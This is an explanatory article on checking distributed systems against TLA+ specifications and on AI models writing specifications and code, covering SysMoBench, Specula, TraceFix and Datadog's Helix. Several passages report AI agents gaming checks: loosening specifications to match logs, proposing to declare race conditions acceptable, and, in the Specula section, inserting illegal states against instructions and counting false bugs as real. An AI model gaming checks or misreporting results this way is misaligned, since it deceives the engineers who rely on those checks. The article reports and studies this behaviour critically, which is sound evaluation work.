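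Existing tests had already been triggering another of the bugs, which could make a machine discard entries that the system had committed. The tests still passed because they checked for errors only at selected points. Trace validation compared every logged step with the specification and rejected the run.

Cirstea, Howard and their colleagues say MongoDB had difficulties because it tried to log every variable instead of letting TLC infer some of them, and because it did not use a TLA+ operator that joins two actions into a single step. The operator helps when a program does in one step what the specification describes in two. CCF's machines, for example, update their election number and process new entries together. Machines cannot log lost messages, so the trace specification uses the same technique to allow messages to disappear before any step. Davis says that MongoDB knew about inferring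 variables in 2020 but worried that it would let bugs through, and the election example shows that it can.

This explains only some of MongoDB's trouble. Inferring variables would have reduced the problem with locks, but neither technique helps when a program briefly has two leaders and the specification rules that out. The CCF team corrected its specification until it described the real system, whereas MongoDB ran out of time. MongoDB's task was also larger, since its replication code has tens of thousands of lines, while CCF has about 2,200 lines of replication code and a specification of about 1,100.

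CCF needed about two engineer-months, spread over four months, which is similar in total effort to MongoDB's ten weeks. But the CCF team spent part of its time adding depth-first search, the operator for joining actions and better debugging to TLC, and other teams can now use these features. Depth-first search cut one check from about an hour to less than a second.

CCF's second specification, which describes what clients can observe, took only about one engineer-week. This is encouraging, because MongoDB's engineers feared that each new specification would take as much work as the first. But it was an easy case, because the second specification has two variables instead of 13 and the engineers could observe everything they needed through CCF's public interface without changing its code.

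CCF now runs trace validation automatically as part of its tests. Its engineers have also started to change the specification before the code, beginning with a message that lets a departing leader nominate its successor.

The etcd project, which maintains a widely used distributed database, has also adopted trace validation. Kuppe's slides describe work with Microsoft Azure on a variant of etcd's Raft library for two full machines and a lighter third one, called a witness. This work included validating traces of the existing library.

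### Checking single steps

After the bug came back, the Internet Computer's engineer chose a less demanding check. During tests, the program records its state before and after each step, and the Apalache checker decides whether the specification allows that step. Because Apalache checks each step separately, tests can start from any convenient state, and the log can omit whatever other parts of the system do between steps. *SysMoBench* (2025), a benchmark for specifications written by AI models, also uses recorded runs to test whether the specifications fit the code.

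The disadvantage is that nobody checks whether the first state was possible. One example is the impossible state from the election proof, in which a is leader while b and c have both voted for b. If an unlogged bug put a program in that state, the next step, b's victory, would still pass. The engineer admits the method is "not really sound" and calls it best-effort.

### Monitoring running systems

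Amazon Web Services (AWS) checks logs from both production and tests against specifications. According to Brooker and Desai, the team behind the P language built a tool for this, PObserve, in 2023. According to P's documentation, PObserve reads the logs a service already writes, so engineers don't have to add log statements, but they do have to write a parser that turns log lines into events. PObserve then sorts the events from all machines by time and passes each one to the parts of the specification that concern it.

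The documentation describes those parts as global invariants, which makes PObserve's check weaker than trace validation. If c votes twice in the election, PObserve detects the error only if b also declares itself leader, because `OneLeader` stays true until then. Trace validation rejects the run at the second vote. Brooker and Desai do not report how many bugs PObserve has found.

Datadog also reuses invariants from its specifications. *Closing the verification loop*, by Keles, Menon and colleagues, describes Helix, a message-streaming service written by AI agents. The agents produced TLA+ specifications from written design decisions, and the team turned the invariants into checks that run in a model checker, in deterministic simulation and on measurements from an internal test environment. For example, a reader must be able to receive every message the service has acknowledged, and a change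 of leader must not lose any of those messages.

Each simulation takes about five seconds. The team first ran 500 per component, and later 10 million across all components. One simulation exposed a data-loss bug: the program deleted entries from memory before they were safely on disk, so a disk fault in between destroyed them. Keles and colleagues estimate that defining invariants takes two to three times as much effort as writing the code itself. They also concede that incomplete invariants can create false confidence, and recommend finding the gaps by monitoring the running system, which is Datadog's own line of business.

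A few tools check a running system directly against a TLA+ specification. *Monitoring and Verification of Multitenant Kubernetes Clusters using TLA+ Trace Checking* (2026) presents one for Kubernetes, which manages programs on large groups of machines, and mentions another for a system that controls computer networks.

### Instrumentation and upkeep

Adding log statements can take a day, as at CCF, or a month, as at MongoDB, depending mainly on how easily the program can record a consistent state. Davis now recommends modelling network messages, which are easy to observe, and avoiding variables that many threads share. *Notes from the TLA+ Community Event* (2025) reports that speakers at a workshop that year still described the method as hard because logs are huge, log statements break easily and distributed systems don't provide a single order of events. Finn Hackett and Ivan Beschastnikh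 presented TraceLink, a tool that compresses the logs and can try all the orders of events consistent with them.

The work continues after the first logs pass. Introducing trace validation at CCF took 88 changes to the trace specification and 107 to the main one. At the Internet Computer, the checker must restart for every pair of recorded states, which slows the tests so much that one engineer calls running them on each code change "just about bearable". The tests fail when a programmer changes the code without updating the specification, provided that some test exercises the change.

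Teams could avoid this upkeep by running the specification itself. Anthropic's *How Datadog built a “universal machine tool” for Claude Code* describes Temper, a Datadog system in which AI agents write specifications instead of code. Temper's central program checks each specification and then executes it, so there is no separate application code to drift from the specification. The central program is still ordinary software, and an error in it could affect every application it runs.

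## Can AI write a specification that describes the real system?

If a system is only an idea, an AI model has to write the TLA+ specification from a description in words. If the system already exists, the model can read the code, and an agent can also run the code and compare its behavior with the specification. AI does much better with existing systems, although the published tests of writing specifications from descriptions used weaker models.

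### From a description in words

Bisharat, Ortiz and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Write Correct TLA+ Specifications?*, tested 30 language models on the first task. They collected 205 specifications, with their human-written comments, from the TLA+ Foundation's public examples and kept 26 for the test. The language models had to reconstruct each of the 26 from its comments. A parser checked the syntax of the results, and TLC checked those that parsed.

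In the study, only 8.6% of the specifications were semantically correct, meaning that TLC accepted them. This is an average over 25 freely downloadable AI models, using the most successful of four prompting styles. The best model, a small version of DeepSeek R1, passed 14 of the 26. The other three styles scored zero, but almost always because of faults in the test set-up, such as TLC being unable to find modules that a specification imported. Those scores are therefore weak evidence about the AI models' abilities.

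A separate test of five commercial AI models used one prompting style. GPT-5 produced valid syntax in all 26 attempts, but only seven of its specifications passed TLC. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 each produced three that passed, and Claude Opus 4.1 and GPT-4o each produced one. Their developers have since released several newer generations of models.

Many of the failures were trivial syntax errors. The AI models wrote ∧ where TLA+ requires `/\`, ended lines with semicolons as in Java, or omitted the row of equals signs that closes a module. A parser reports such errors at once, but the test gave each model only one attempt, without the parser's output. An engineer would not work like that, so the test probably understates how useful the models are in practice.

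The test can also pass a specification that describes the wrong system, because TLC accepts any specification that runs and satisfies its own invariants. The specification with the typing error, in which no machine could ever stand for election, would have counted as correct.

Spencer, Bisharat and colleagues (2026) tried to address both problems in *TLA-Prover*. They trained gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, on 1,053 good specifications. They then gave it broken specifications to repair and rewarded it according to how far its repairs got through the parser and TLC.

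An AI model can easily cheat if a TLC pass is all that counts, because the invariant `TypeOK == TRUE` holds in every state of every system. The researchers therefore also altered each invariant slightly, ran TLC again, and gave full credit only if the altered invariant failed. For example, if a counter `n` starts at 0 and never exceeds 2, the invariant `n \in 0..2` holds, but the altered invariant `n \in 1..2` fails in the initial state.

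Before training, the AI model solved none of 30 new problems. It solved four after training on the examples and nine after the repair training. All nine solutions also passed the test with altered invariants, but most followed one simple template, with a few small actions and an invariant that limits the range of a variable. The model solved one of three consensus problems and none of the nine about communication, concurrency or transactions, which matter most for distributed systems.

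Feedback from TLC helped during training but not when the AI model was answering. When Spencer and colleagues showed the model the error message and let it try again up to three times, it kept repeating the same wrong structure and still solved only nine problems. With eight fresh attempts and no feedback, it solved 11. An error message shows where a specification fails, but the model has to understand the system well enough to work out why.

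### AI as an expert's assistant

Larger AI models could already use such feedback in 2025. In *AI is a gamechanger for TLA+ users* (Computer Things, 2025), Hillel Wayne describes trying Claude 3.7 in a code editor where it could run the parser. Claude read each error message, fixed the mistake and reran the parser until the specification was valid. It also correctly explained counterexamples of more than 20 steps, a skill that beginners take a long time to learn.

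Claude was good at other routine work too. Every TLA+ action has to state which variables stay the same, and Claude added these lines throughout a specification, such as `leaders' = leaders` in the election. It rewrote a single-process specification to cover several processes. It could also turn a precise description of a property into TLA+.

Claude was much worse at deciding what to model. When Wayne asked it to suggest properties, nearly all were trivial, uninteresting or tied to details of the code. When TLC found a race condition, Claude often proposed declaring race conditions acceptable or adding a rule that they never happen. Either change makes the check pass, but the real system needs a mechanism that prevents the race. Claude also tried to translate a `sleep` command from a Python program into the specification, instead of treating the pause as a gap between two actions.

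One expert ran these trials with an AI model that is now old, but the results fit the distinction between learning the notation and learning to abstract. Claude had largely mastered the notation but was weak at abstraction. Wayne suspected that some of its mistakes came from a lack of information, since it had only his prompts and an occasional script. An AI working from an existing program has much more information.

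### How SysMoBench grades a specification of real code

*SysMoBench* gives AI models the code of eleven real systems and grades the TLA+ they write. The smallest system, a distributed queue, has 175 lines of code, and the largest, ZooKeeper's leader election, has 5,360. Grading has four phases:

1. **Syntax.** The parser checks whether the specification is valid TLA+.
2. **Runtime.** TLC explores the specification, and the score is the share of its actions that TLC can execute without an error.
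3. **Conformance.** The graders compare the specification with recorded runs of the real program.
4. **Invariants.** TLC checks properties that the real system should have, such as "at most one thread holds the lock", and the score is the share that hold.

The last two phases catch opposite mistakes. A specification that allows every possible step would match any recording but violate the invariants. One that allows no steps would satisfy every safety invariant but match no recording.

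SysMoBench makes the task easier in two ways. The prompt lists which actions the specification must contain and which details it should leave out, so humans have done much of the abstraction. Humans also write the invariants, and a second AI model only adapts them to the variable names in each specification. The benchmark therefore does not test whether an AI model can work out what must be true of a system.

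The first results, from 2025, were poor for anything large. All four AI models tested could describe a simple lock. For etcd's implementation of Raft, only Claude Sonnet 4 wrote valid syntax from a plain prompt, and its specification matched the program for one action in thirteen. Across the benchmark, the specifications violated 8% of the safety properties and 42% of the liveness properties, often because fairness conditions were missing or wrong.

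The benchmark's developers published newer results in May 2026 in an article for SIGOPS, a professional group for operating-systems research. Their new method of grading conformance cuts each recording into windows, each containing one action and the states before and after it. TLC checks each window separately, much as Apalache does for the Internet Computer, and the result is a pass rate for every action.

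With this method, TLC can check the rest of the run even after an early mismatch like the one that stopped it at MongoDB. The method also reveals gaps in the recordings. For one kind of lock, an action had no windows because the recorded run never used that part of the code.

The method works less well when the recorded state is incomplete. The developers record only the length of a machine's log and the election number of its last entry, so they can't fully check an action that reads an entry in the middle. They relax such checks by hand.

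In the May results, most AI models scored close to 100% on syntax. Runtime scores ranged from 30% to 92%. Scores averaged about 46% for conformance and 41% for invariants.

The benchmark's leaderboard gives higher averages for eleven AI models, about 70% for conformance and 62% for invariants. The difference may come from how each average counts specifications that failed an earlier phase. Among the AI models that work without an agent, Gemini 3.1 Pro scores highest at 87% overall, followed by Claude Opus 4.7 at 83% and GPT-5.4 at 80%. Anthropic has since released Opus 4.8, Opus 5 and Opus 5.5, so even these scores probably understate what current AI models can do.

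### Writing down the textbook instead of the program

The developers began the project after asking Claude for a specification of etcd's Raft code. The result parsed, ran and looked professional, but it was essentially the specification from the appendix of the Raft paper and contained very little about etcd. AI models have been trained on almost every TLA+ example on the internet, so they can reproduce one more easily than they can work out how a particular program behaves.

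Claude Sonnet's specification of ZooKeeper's leader election shows how this goes wrong. Each ZooKeeper server keeps a table with one vote per sender, and a newer vote from the same sender replaces the older one. Sonnet instead used a set that only grows:

```
recvVotes' = recvVotes \cup {newVote}
```

Textbook algorithms often collect votes this way, but here it produces states that the program can never reach. Suppose three servers, A, B and C, hold an election. A votes for B, and B first votes for itself and then, in a later round, for C. In the real program, the only vote for B in A's table is then A's own. In Sonnet's specification, the set still contains B's old vote, so B appears to have votes from two of the three servers. TLC could then report an election error that ZooKeeper doesn't have.

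The second mistake has the opposite effect. ZooKeeper numbers its election rounds, and a server may receive a message from a later round than its own. The program then moves the server to the later round and processes the message. Sonnet's specification allows a server to process a message only under this condition:

```
m.electionEpoch <= logicalClock[s]
```

Here `m.electionEpoch` is the message's round and `logicalClock[s]` is the server's round. Under this specification, a server in round 1 can therefore never process a message from round 2, although this happens in every ordinary election.

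The second mistake is more dangerous because TLC never checks what happens in a state the specification can't reach, so it reports no error there. The first mistake causes a false alarm, which leads an engineer to investigate and find the faulty specification. Neither mistake is a syntax error, so only comparing the specification with the running program would reliably catch them.

### Why an agent does better than a single answer

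The same research team built Specula, an agent that reads a program, writes a specification and uses it to look for bugs. SIGOPS reports that Specula achieved full conformance and invariant scores on SysMoBench, but the result is not fully independent because the team also designed that benchmark.

Cheng, Su and colleagues (2026) also compared Specula with simpler agents on five further systems, including MongoDB. They hand-wrote the invariants used for grading. The first row of the table shows Claude Code without any special tools, and the second shows it with the official TLA+ tools.

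| Agent and AI model | Runtime | Conformance | Invariants | Bugs found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Opus 4.8 | 79% | 70% | 84% | 2 |
| Claude Code with TLA+ tools, Opus 4.8 | 82% | 75% | 82% | 3 |
| Specula, Opus 4.8 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 62 |
| Specula, Sonnet 4.6 | 100% | 90% | 90% | 10 |
| Specula, Haiku 4.5 | 56% | 51% | 17% | 0 |

Access to a parser and a model checker made little difference. Those tools can show that a specification is inconsistent, but not that it describes a different program. Specula's advantage comes mainly from repeatedly checking its specifications against the real code.

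Specula starts by reading the code, its revision history and users' bug reports. According to its documentation, it also looks for places where the code deviates from the published algorithm, if there is one. It has to cite evidence for every invariant. For instance, Raft requires a majority of machines to store an entry on disk before the entry counts as committed. The revision history showed that MongoDB can be configured to count entries as committed when they are only in memory, so Specula wrote a weaker invariant for MongoDB.

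The agent then writes the specification, adds log statements to the program, runs it, and uses trace validation to check the logged behavior against the specification. If they don't match, the agent fixes the specification or the log statements.

The easiest way to make a specification match a recorded run is to let it allow more behavior, so an agent can pass this step without describing the system correctly. In Kudu, a database that uses Raft, machines discard log entries that conflict with new ones from the leader. The agent changed its specification so that a machine always discarded the end of its log when new entries arrived. The recorded runs then matched, but TLC found that a delayed message could now make a machine discard a committed entry, which violated one of the invariants. The agent then had to find the correct rule.

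When TLC finds a violation in a specification that matches the logs, the agent tries to reproduce the failure in the real program. It writes a test and adds pauses to force the events into the right order. It is instructed not to insert a faulty state directly.

Cheng and colleagues applied Specula to 48 systems. It had to repair its specification for all 48 and also revised an invariant for 36. Of the violations it tried to reproduce, 47.5% were real bugs and 48.8% came from mistakes in the specification or its invariants. Without the attempt to reproduce them, about half of its alarms would have been false.

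The process still needs a strong AI model. With Sonnet 4.6, 39 false bugs reached the reproduction step. The agent correctly dropped 33 of them after failing to reproduce them. For the other six, it violated its instructions by putting an illegal state into the running program, and counted the bugs as real. Cheng and colleagues saw no such violations with Opus 4.8. As with TLA-Prover, feedback from a checker helps only if the AI model can interpret it.

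### The bugs Specula found

Specula found 249 bugs in the 48 systems, 207 of them new. Checking one system took 1.4 to 9.9 hours and cost $19 to $168, with a median cost of $57. The same researchers had previously needed months to write such specifications by hand.

One of the new bugs was in libgomp, a library that comes with the GCC compiler and coordinates a program's threads. Threads wait for each other at a barrier, and under one rare order of events a thread could wake up and go back to sleep without detecting that work remained. The program would then hang forever. A developer confirmed the bug, which had been in the library for about five years. The run that found it took about six hours, and people spent another hour and a half reviewing the results.

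By July 2026, the researchers had reported 89 of the bugs, and developers had confirmed 68 and fixed 24. None of the 15 bugs that Specula found in MongoDB had been confirmed. The researchers say there were no false positives because the agent reproduced the failures in the real code. But a developer may consider a reproducible behaviour acceptable, so the confirmed bugs are the strongest evidence.

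The specifications also have limits that a perfect benchmark score doesn't reveal. Fewer than 1% of Specula's invariants are liveness properties, although TLC's deadlock check catches some of the same errors. A specification can match every recorded run and still be wrong about code that no test exercised. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that such gaps can leave bugs undetected, and that the agent may miss properties that a system should have.

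### Azure Storage and the Claude Agent SDK

In May 2025, Cheng Huang of Microsoft described how AI had found a race condition in Azure Storage, the company's cloud storage service. GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant, used OpenAI's o3 to plan the work and Claude 3.7 Sonnet to carry it out. The engineers supplied only the name of a feature and the directory containing its code.

The AI wrote a specification with more than ten invariants, and the most important one was exactly what the engineers had expected. But the specification left out two mechanisms that protect the data. An engineer noticed the first, which rejects a write if the data has changed since the writer last read it. The AI found the second, a lock, after the engineers told it to study the code's history.

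Within hours, the work revealed that a machine just replaced as leader could delete data while the new leader was adding a reference to it. Code reviews and extensive testing had missed this fault, and Huang thought it would probably have happened in production eventually.

Huang, who had written TLA+ specifications for a decade, is quoted in Computer Things as concluding that this one "rivals human work". Outsiders can't judge that because Azure Storage's code is private. The AI also didn't work entirely on its own, since Huang says engineers had to prompt it before it added either of the missing mechanisms.

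The later *Lamport Agent* (2025) presents a tool based on the same approach and applies it to 3FS, an open-source file system from the Chinese AI company DeepSeek. This demonstration is easier to examine because the complete chat history and all the files the agent produced are public. Antithesis' *Verifying formal models of Raft implementations* (2026) describes similar work with AI and TLA+ on the Raft libraries of etcd and HashiCorp.

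The case that made TLA+ famous in September 2026 is the least documented. Boris Cherny posted that he had used Claude Opus 5.5 on the Claude Agent SDK, Anthropic's toolkit for building AI agents. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) summarises the result as 16 pull requests (proposed code changes) that fixed bugs and race conditions after "a couple of short prompts". Tolmach and Klaus, who work for Runtime Verification, a company that sells verification services, accept that the bugs are real but add that such a run doesn't establish that the code is correct.

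The result can't be credited to TLA+ alone. According to Tolmach and Klaus, Cherny had the AI model formalise the code in Lean "and sometimes TLA+". Mészáros and colleagues say the model used both languages to model parts of the toolkit, while Computer Things mentions only TLA+. The 16 are also code changes, and the number of bugs may be different. Cherny works for the company that makes both the AI model and the toolkit.

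It is also unclear whether the bugs would have turned up without a formal model. Cherny's post describes everyday work, with no comparison run in which the same AI model searched the code without writing specifications. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) compared four ways of using language models to find logic errors in programs, and the simplest methods worked best. With Specula, TLC exposed 200 of the 249 bugs, and the agent noticed the other 49 while reading the code and writing the specification.

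## How can a specification check code that an AI writes?

Coding agents now write code faster than people can read it. In September 2026, Anthropic's model Claude wrote more than 90% of the contributions to the company's own code, and in the third quarter each engineer added over 45 times as much code per day as in 2024. These figures come from 金融界's *Anthropic披露，2026年9月其代码库超90%贡献内容由Claude编写* (2026), a Chinese news report on the amended filing for Anthropic's stock-market listing. An engineer who spent half an hour a day reading colleagues' changes in 2024 would need more than 22 hours to read 45 times as much. Anthropic has a commercial interest in these figures because it sells Claude, and more code doesn't always mean more useful work, but even much slower growth would make reading every line impractical. At Google, AI generated 75% of new code by April 2026, up from 25% in 2024, according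 to Semafor's *Google CEO says 75% of company’s new code is AI-generated* (2026).

Tests can't fully replace reading the code. Eisele (2026) points out in *Formal Verification for AI-Generated Java* that an agent can write the code, the tests and the explanation in one conversation, and a person still has to decide whether the tests check the right things. A specification is usually shorter than the program, so a person can still read it and judge whether it is right. The team then has to connect the specification to the generated code. There are four main ways to do this, and a team can combine them.

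### Checking the design before an agent writes the code

The simplest way is to write a specification, correct it until TLC finds no violation, and then give it to a coding agent as its instructions. The agent has less to guess than it would with a description in words. Trencséni recommends writing production code from a checked specification because the programmers of both faulty PaxosLease systems had worked from the published pseudocode, which gives the timer rule in an unsafe form.

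StreamNative, which sells data-streaming services, released the verified specification of its storage protocol before the code, with coding agents in mind. StreamNative's *open sourcing the leaderless log protocol behind ursa* (2026) points to Kafka to explain this choice. Kafka's protocol initially had no formal specification, so programmers who wanted to connect to Kafka from other languages had to work out its behaviour from the Java source code.

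Gregory Terzian had a language model write multithreaded Rust from a TLA+ specification. The TLA+ Foundation's *GenAI-accelerated TLA+ challenge* describes his project, which came third in a 2025 competition won by the developers of Specula. Terzian refined the specification in stages. For the election among three machines, one stage might record a vote in a single step, and the next might split that step into saving the vote to disk and sending it. TLC can check that the more detailed specification refines the simpler one, and the added detail leaves the agent fewer decisions to make when it writes the Rust. The Foundation describes fully verified code generation as a possible result of this approach, not as something Terzian achieved.

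*AI-Assisted Formal Methods*, a blog post by an engineer who had written over two dozen TLA+ specifications without AI, describes a faster trial. With AI, the engineer specified two-phase commit in about an hour and took a few more hours to turn the specification into Rust code that Verus could verify. Two-phase commit is a textbook example, so this is weak evidence about unfamiliar protocols.

Without such a proof, nothing compares the finished code with the specification. Markus Eisele's Java trial shows what can happen when an agent splits something that the specification treats as a single step.

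Eisele sketched a program with one item in stock and two callers who try to reserve it, and asked a coding agent to write the program, the formal models and a proof. The rule was that stock must never become negative. In a deliberately broken version, the program reads the stock and, if it is above zero, subtracts one:

| Step | Caller A | Caller B | Stock |
|---|---|---|---|
| start | | | 1 |
| 1 | reads 1 | | 1 |
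| 2 | | reads 1 | 1 |
| 3 | subtracts one | | 0 |
| 4 | | subtracts one | −1 |

The arithmetic is correct. Eisele also tested the reservation rule on a thousand random stock values, but this can't expose the race because each run has only one caller. A TLA+ specification that reads the stock and subtracts from it in one action would pass too, even though the program is broken.

The election has the same weakness. `Vote` checks that a machine hasn't voted and records its vote, both in one step. Suppose an agent writes a program in which two threads on the same machine handle requests from two candidates. If both threads check before either records a vote, the machine can vote twice. TLC's check of all 38 states is still correct, but it doesn't cover this program.

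Trencséni's remedy is to translate the finished code back into a specification and check that as well. The translation has to keep the two steps separate, or it will hide the error again.

### Turning the specification into tests

A team can also rewrite the specification's invariants in the program's language and test them while it runs. For the election, a test would collect the leaders from all machines after every step and fail if there were two. The same invariants can serve as assertions in the running service or as conditions in a simulator.

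Counterexamples can become tests too. Eisele's agent wrote a test that stops both callers right after they read the stock and releases them together, so the error occurs every time. *AgentRFC* (2026) automates this for protocols that AI agents use to communicate. TLC exports each counterexample as a file, and a second program replays it against a live implementation. TLC normally stops at the first violation, so *AgentRFC* checks its 11 invariants in separate runs to get a counterexample for each one that fails. Replaying the counterexamples shows whether a flaw in the design also exists in the code. If the design is correct, TLC has no counterexample to export, so this method can't reveal errors in the code.

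*Sedeve-Kit, a Specification-Driven Development Framework for Building Distributed Systems* (2025) presents a broader tool. The specification controls the whole test, including the order of events, so developers don't have to write test cases or prepare test data.

Tests like these still apply after the agent's conversation ends. Eisele wants the build to check the stock rule when the next agent edits the inventory class, even if that agent never reads the original instructions.

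But like AWS's PObserve, these tests check only invariants, so they can miss a forbidden step such as a double vote. Eisele notes that a `reserve` method that always refuses would also keep stock from going negative. He therefore added ordinary tests to check that available stock can be reserved and that each successful reservation uses one item.

### Comparing recorded runs with the specification

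Trace validation checks the program's steps as well. The agent writes the log statements along with the program, and if TLC rejects a log, the agent corrects the program.

Recording each machine's state could be easier in new code than it was at MongoDB, where engineers had to fit logging around existing locks, because an agent can design the program with recording in mind. But the best-documented work with agents, by Cheng and colleagues, starts from existing programs and corrects the specification until it matches the code. For generated code, the specification has to stay fixed while the agent corrects the program.

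An agent can make a mismatch disappear without correcting the program, either by loosening the specification, as Specula did with Kudu, or by changing what the program logs. A team that relies on this method should therefore require a person to approve any change to the specification, and should review the log statements, which are few compared with the rest of the code.

### Returning counterexamples to an agent for repair

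Because a counterexample lists the exact steps that lead to a failure, an agent can use it as a bug report. Researchers at Rutgers University built TraceFix on this idea. It repairs the rules by which several AI agents coordinate their work, rather than program code. Agents that share files and send each other messages face the same hazards as the machines in a distributed system. *TraceFix* describes these steps:

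1. An AI model, Claude Opus 4.6, reads a task and lists the agents, the resources that only one agent may use at a time, and the messages that each may send to another.
2. It writes a procedure for each agent in PlusCal. Where an agent has a choice, such as approving a document or asking for changes, the procedure contains both options, so TLC explores both.
3. TLC looks for deadlocks, for two agents that hold the same lock, and for locks or unread messages left over at the end.
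4. If TLC finds a violation, the AI model receives the counterexample and edits the procedures. It doesn't change the list of agents, resources and messages.
5. Once TLC finds no more violations, each procedure becomes part of an agent's prompt. While the agents work, a monitor blocks any use of a lock or message that isn't on the list.

In one faulty procedure, a developer holds the code repository and waits for the build server, while a test runner holds the build server and waits for the repository. After the repair, the developer and the test runner each use only one of the two. In another faulty procedure, a reviewer leaves after three approvals, but a developer whose build fails later needs a fourth. After the repair, the reviewer stays until every developer has reported being done.

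The researchers tried TraceFix on 48 tasks of their own design. Thirty procedures passed TLC on the first attempt, and the other 18 passed after one to four repairs. Deadlocks caused 20 of the 29 repair attempts. The nine tasks that involved only locks all passed on the first attempt, probably because taking locks in a fixed order is a well-known solution. Messages combined with retries caused most of the problems.

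An agent can also pass the check by removing the behaviour that makes checking difficult. In five repair attempts prompted by a search that took too long, the AI model allowed fewer waiting messages or simplified the retries in the specification. The check then passed, but it no longer covered everything the task required. The danger would be greater if the agent could also change the properties, as Claude tried to do when it suggested to Wayne that they declare a race condition acceptable. TraceFix applies the same kinds of property to every task.

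### redis-rust: adding checks as errors slip through

Datadog has published the most detailed accounts of agents building whole distributed systems under such checks. Datadog engineers wrote these accounts, and they recommend monitoring, which the company sells, as the final check.

The company's first attempt, redis-rust, was a replacement for Redis, a database that keeps its data in memory. A single agent, Claude Code with Opus 4.5, produced a working server within a few hours. It compiled and passed its tests, but Keles and colleagues found that many details were subtly wrong. Some error messages, for example, differed from those of Redis. The engineers then added checks one layer at a time, each in response to something the earlier ones had missed or could not test:

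| Check | What it does |
|---|---|
| Simple lookup table | Runs beside the server and compares the answers after every operation |
| Deterministic simulation | Tests the effects of timing and injected faults |
| TLA+ specifications | Describe how machines copy data and pass on news, and supply invariants for the simulation |
| Kani, a verifier for Rust | Proves, within set bounds, that copies of the data merge correctly |
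| Maelstrom and Knossos | Run one, three and five machines and check that operations appear to take effect one at a time |
| Redis's own test suite | Checks the commands that the agent had implemented |

The lookup table caught basic errors but couldn't test unlucky timing, so the engineers added simulation. They wrote TLA+ specifications only after that, when the simulator needed a definition of which states were wrong.

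The engineers next sent redis-rust the same requests as a Redis cluster in a staging environment, an internal copy of the production systems. Response times were similar, but redis-rust used eight times as much memory. One cause was that it reserved 512 buffers at startup to improve its results on a speed test. Within minutes, the agent made three changes that cut memory use by 87%, which would bring it to about the level of Redis. The checks in the table couldn't have found this problem, because a program that uses too much memory can still give correct answers. They did catch a later change by the agent that reduced the server's processor time but broke the rule that operations must appear to take effect one at a time.

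### Helix: specifying the rules before the code

Datadog's engineers set the main invariants for Helix, a Kafka-compatible streaming service, before any agent wrote code. Several agents, mostly Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, then designed and built the parts. The agents could not decide for themselves what the system guarantees. For example, whether the service may acknowledge a message before safely storing it is a product decision, and an agent that made it differently in two components could cause data loss.

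Generating the TLA+ specifications from written design decisions exposed ambiguities early. Datadog rates its methods as follows:

| Method | Time | Confidence, according to Datadog |
|---|---|---|
| TLA+ specification | Two minutes to read | Understanding |
| Deterministic simulation | About 5 seconds | High |
| Stateright, a model checker for Rust | 30 to 60 seconds | Proof |
| Kani | About 60 seconds | Proof within bounds |
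| Measurements and speed tests | Seconds to minutes | Ground truth |

Stateright's results fall short of proof because, like TLC, it can only search the finite model it is given. Datadog values its TLA+ specifications mainly because people and agents can learn from them in minutes what would take hours to work out from the code.

Simulation did most of the checking. It runs the real code with random faults in the network, disks and machines, and lengthens the periods in which concurrent operations can interfere with each other. The agent can replay a failure and trace it to a line of code. The team started with 500 runs per component and then did 10 million. At five seconds each, 10 million runs take about 580 days of computing time, or 14 hours on a thousand processors.

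The data-loss bug mentioned earlier was in the write-ahead log, a file where a database records changes before applying them. The program removed a segment of the log from memory before saving it to disk. When the simulator made the disk fail, the program never retried the write, so the data was lost.

The agent fixed the bug with copy-on-write, which changes a copy and keeps the original until the change is complete. Keles and colleagues say that unit tests don't find such bugs and that a reviewer might, "on a good day". A TLA+ specification would also miss the bug if it modeled saving to disk as a single step that always succeeds.

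Tests of the whole system followed the component tests. The system tests checked invariants that included a rule that a reader's position in the stream may only move forward.

The people on the project defined the system and its invariants, strengthened the simulation, set targets and approved changes to the architecture. The agents drafted designs, wrote the components, fixed failures and made the code faster, and they had to undo any optimisation that failed the simulation. The people also decided on the most important change for speed, a switch to components that communicate only by messages. A day later, Helix reached about 93% of the disk's maximum speed and still passed the simulations.

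A cluster of three machines then handled about 10,000 messages per second in staging. Sending a message took 22 milliseconds on average, compared with 116 for the existing Kafka cluster. These results don't establish how Helix behaves in production. In July 2026, Anthropic reported that Datadog was still rolling it out, and that getting it ready had required far more time and people than building a working version, which took a few days.

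### How directly the specification checked Helix

The TLA+ specifications checked Helix only indirectly. TLC can find errors in the design of Helix's Raft component. The other tools examined the code, using invariants that the team had carried over from TLA+ into Rust. The team did not carry over the actions, which define the permitted steps. Keles and colleagues report no trace validation, which would have checked those steps as well.

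An invariant's meaning can also change when it is translated from the specification into a check on the code. Suppose the specification requires that a reader can receive every acknowledged message, but the Rust check covers only messages that the current leader has acknowledged. The check would then fail to detect a message lost during a change of leader. Using the same invariants in several tools reduces the risk of omissions, but it doesn't help if the same mistake is made in all of them.

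Keles and colleagues also don't say how many bugs each method found, or how many TLC found in the designs. Their account is good evidence that simulation with explicit invariants can find serious errors in AI-written code, but it doesn't show how much worse Helix would have been if the team had skipped TLA+ and written those invariants in plain English.

Datadog's Temper system executes specifications directly, without translating them into Rust. Before it loads a specification, it checks that every action is possible and every invariant is inductive, visits all reachable states, simulates faults, and tries about a thousand random sequences of actions. These checks take less than a second for a small specification. In the Helix project, Datadog uses Temper to manage the agents, connect their tools and control the service, but not to replace the code that stores messages.

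In one narrow case, Datadog lets AI-written code into a running service without human review. Chen and Nalla describe the service, Unicron, in *Closing the verification loop, Part 2*. It calculates sums and averages for customers' dashboards, and an AI model rewrites the calculation to make it faster for a particular customer. The server accepts the new version only if its output matches the old version's on real messages that the model has never received. If the model had received them, it could write the expected answers into the code. One rewritten function handled 26,263 messages per second instead of 7,106.

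Here the old function serves as the specification, so any error in it would probably carry over to the new version. Chen and Nalla say this autonomy is possible because a machine can check every property they care about in such a constrained function. A new replication protocol has no old version to compare it with.

### Do agents do better with a specification?

No published experiment seems to compare coding agents building the same distributed system with and without a specification. Datadog's Courier took a year to build by hand, while a working version of Helix took a few days, but that difference is due more to AI than to TLA+.

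A test of TraceFix comes closest to a controlled comparison. For 15 tasks, the researchers gave the agents either a procedure that had passed TLC or one that had failed, and kept everything else the same. Across 270 runs, the agents ended up stuck 31.1% of the time with procedures that had failed and 14.1% of the time with those that had passed. The average share of objectives completed was 72.6% with the failed procedures and 82.1% with the others. The difference was largest when the researchers injected faults.

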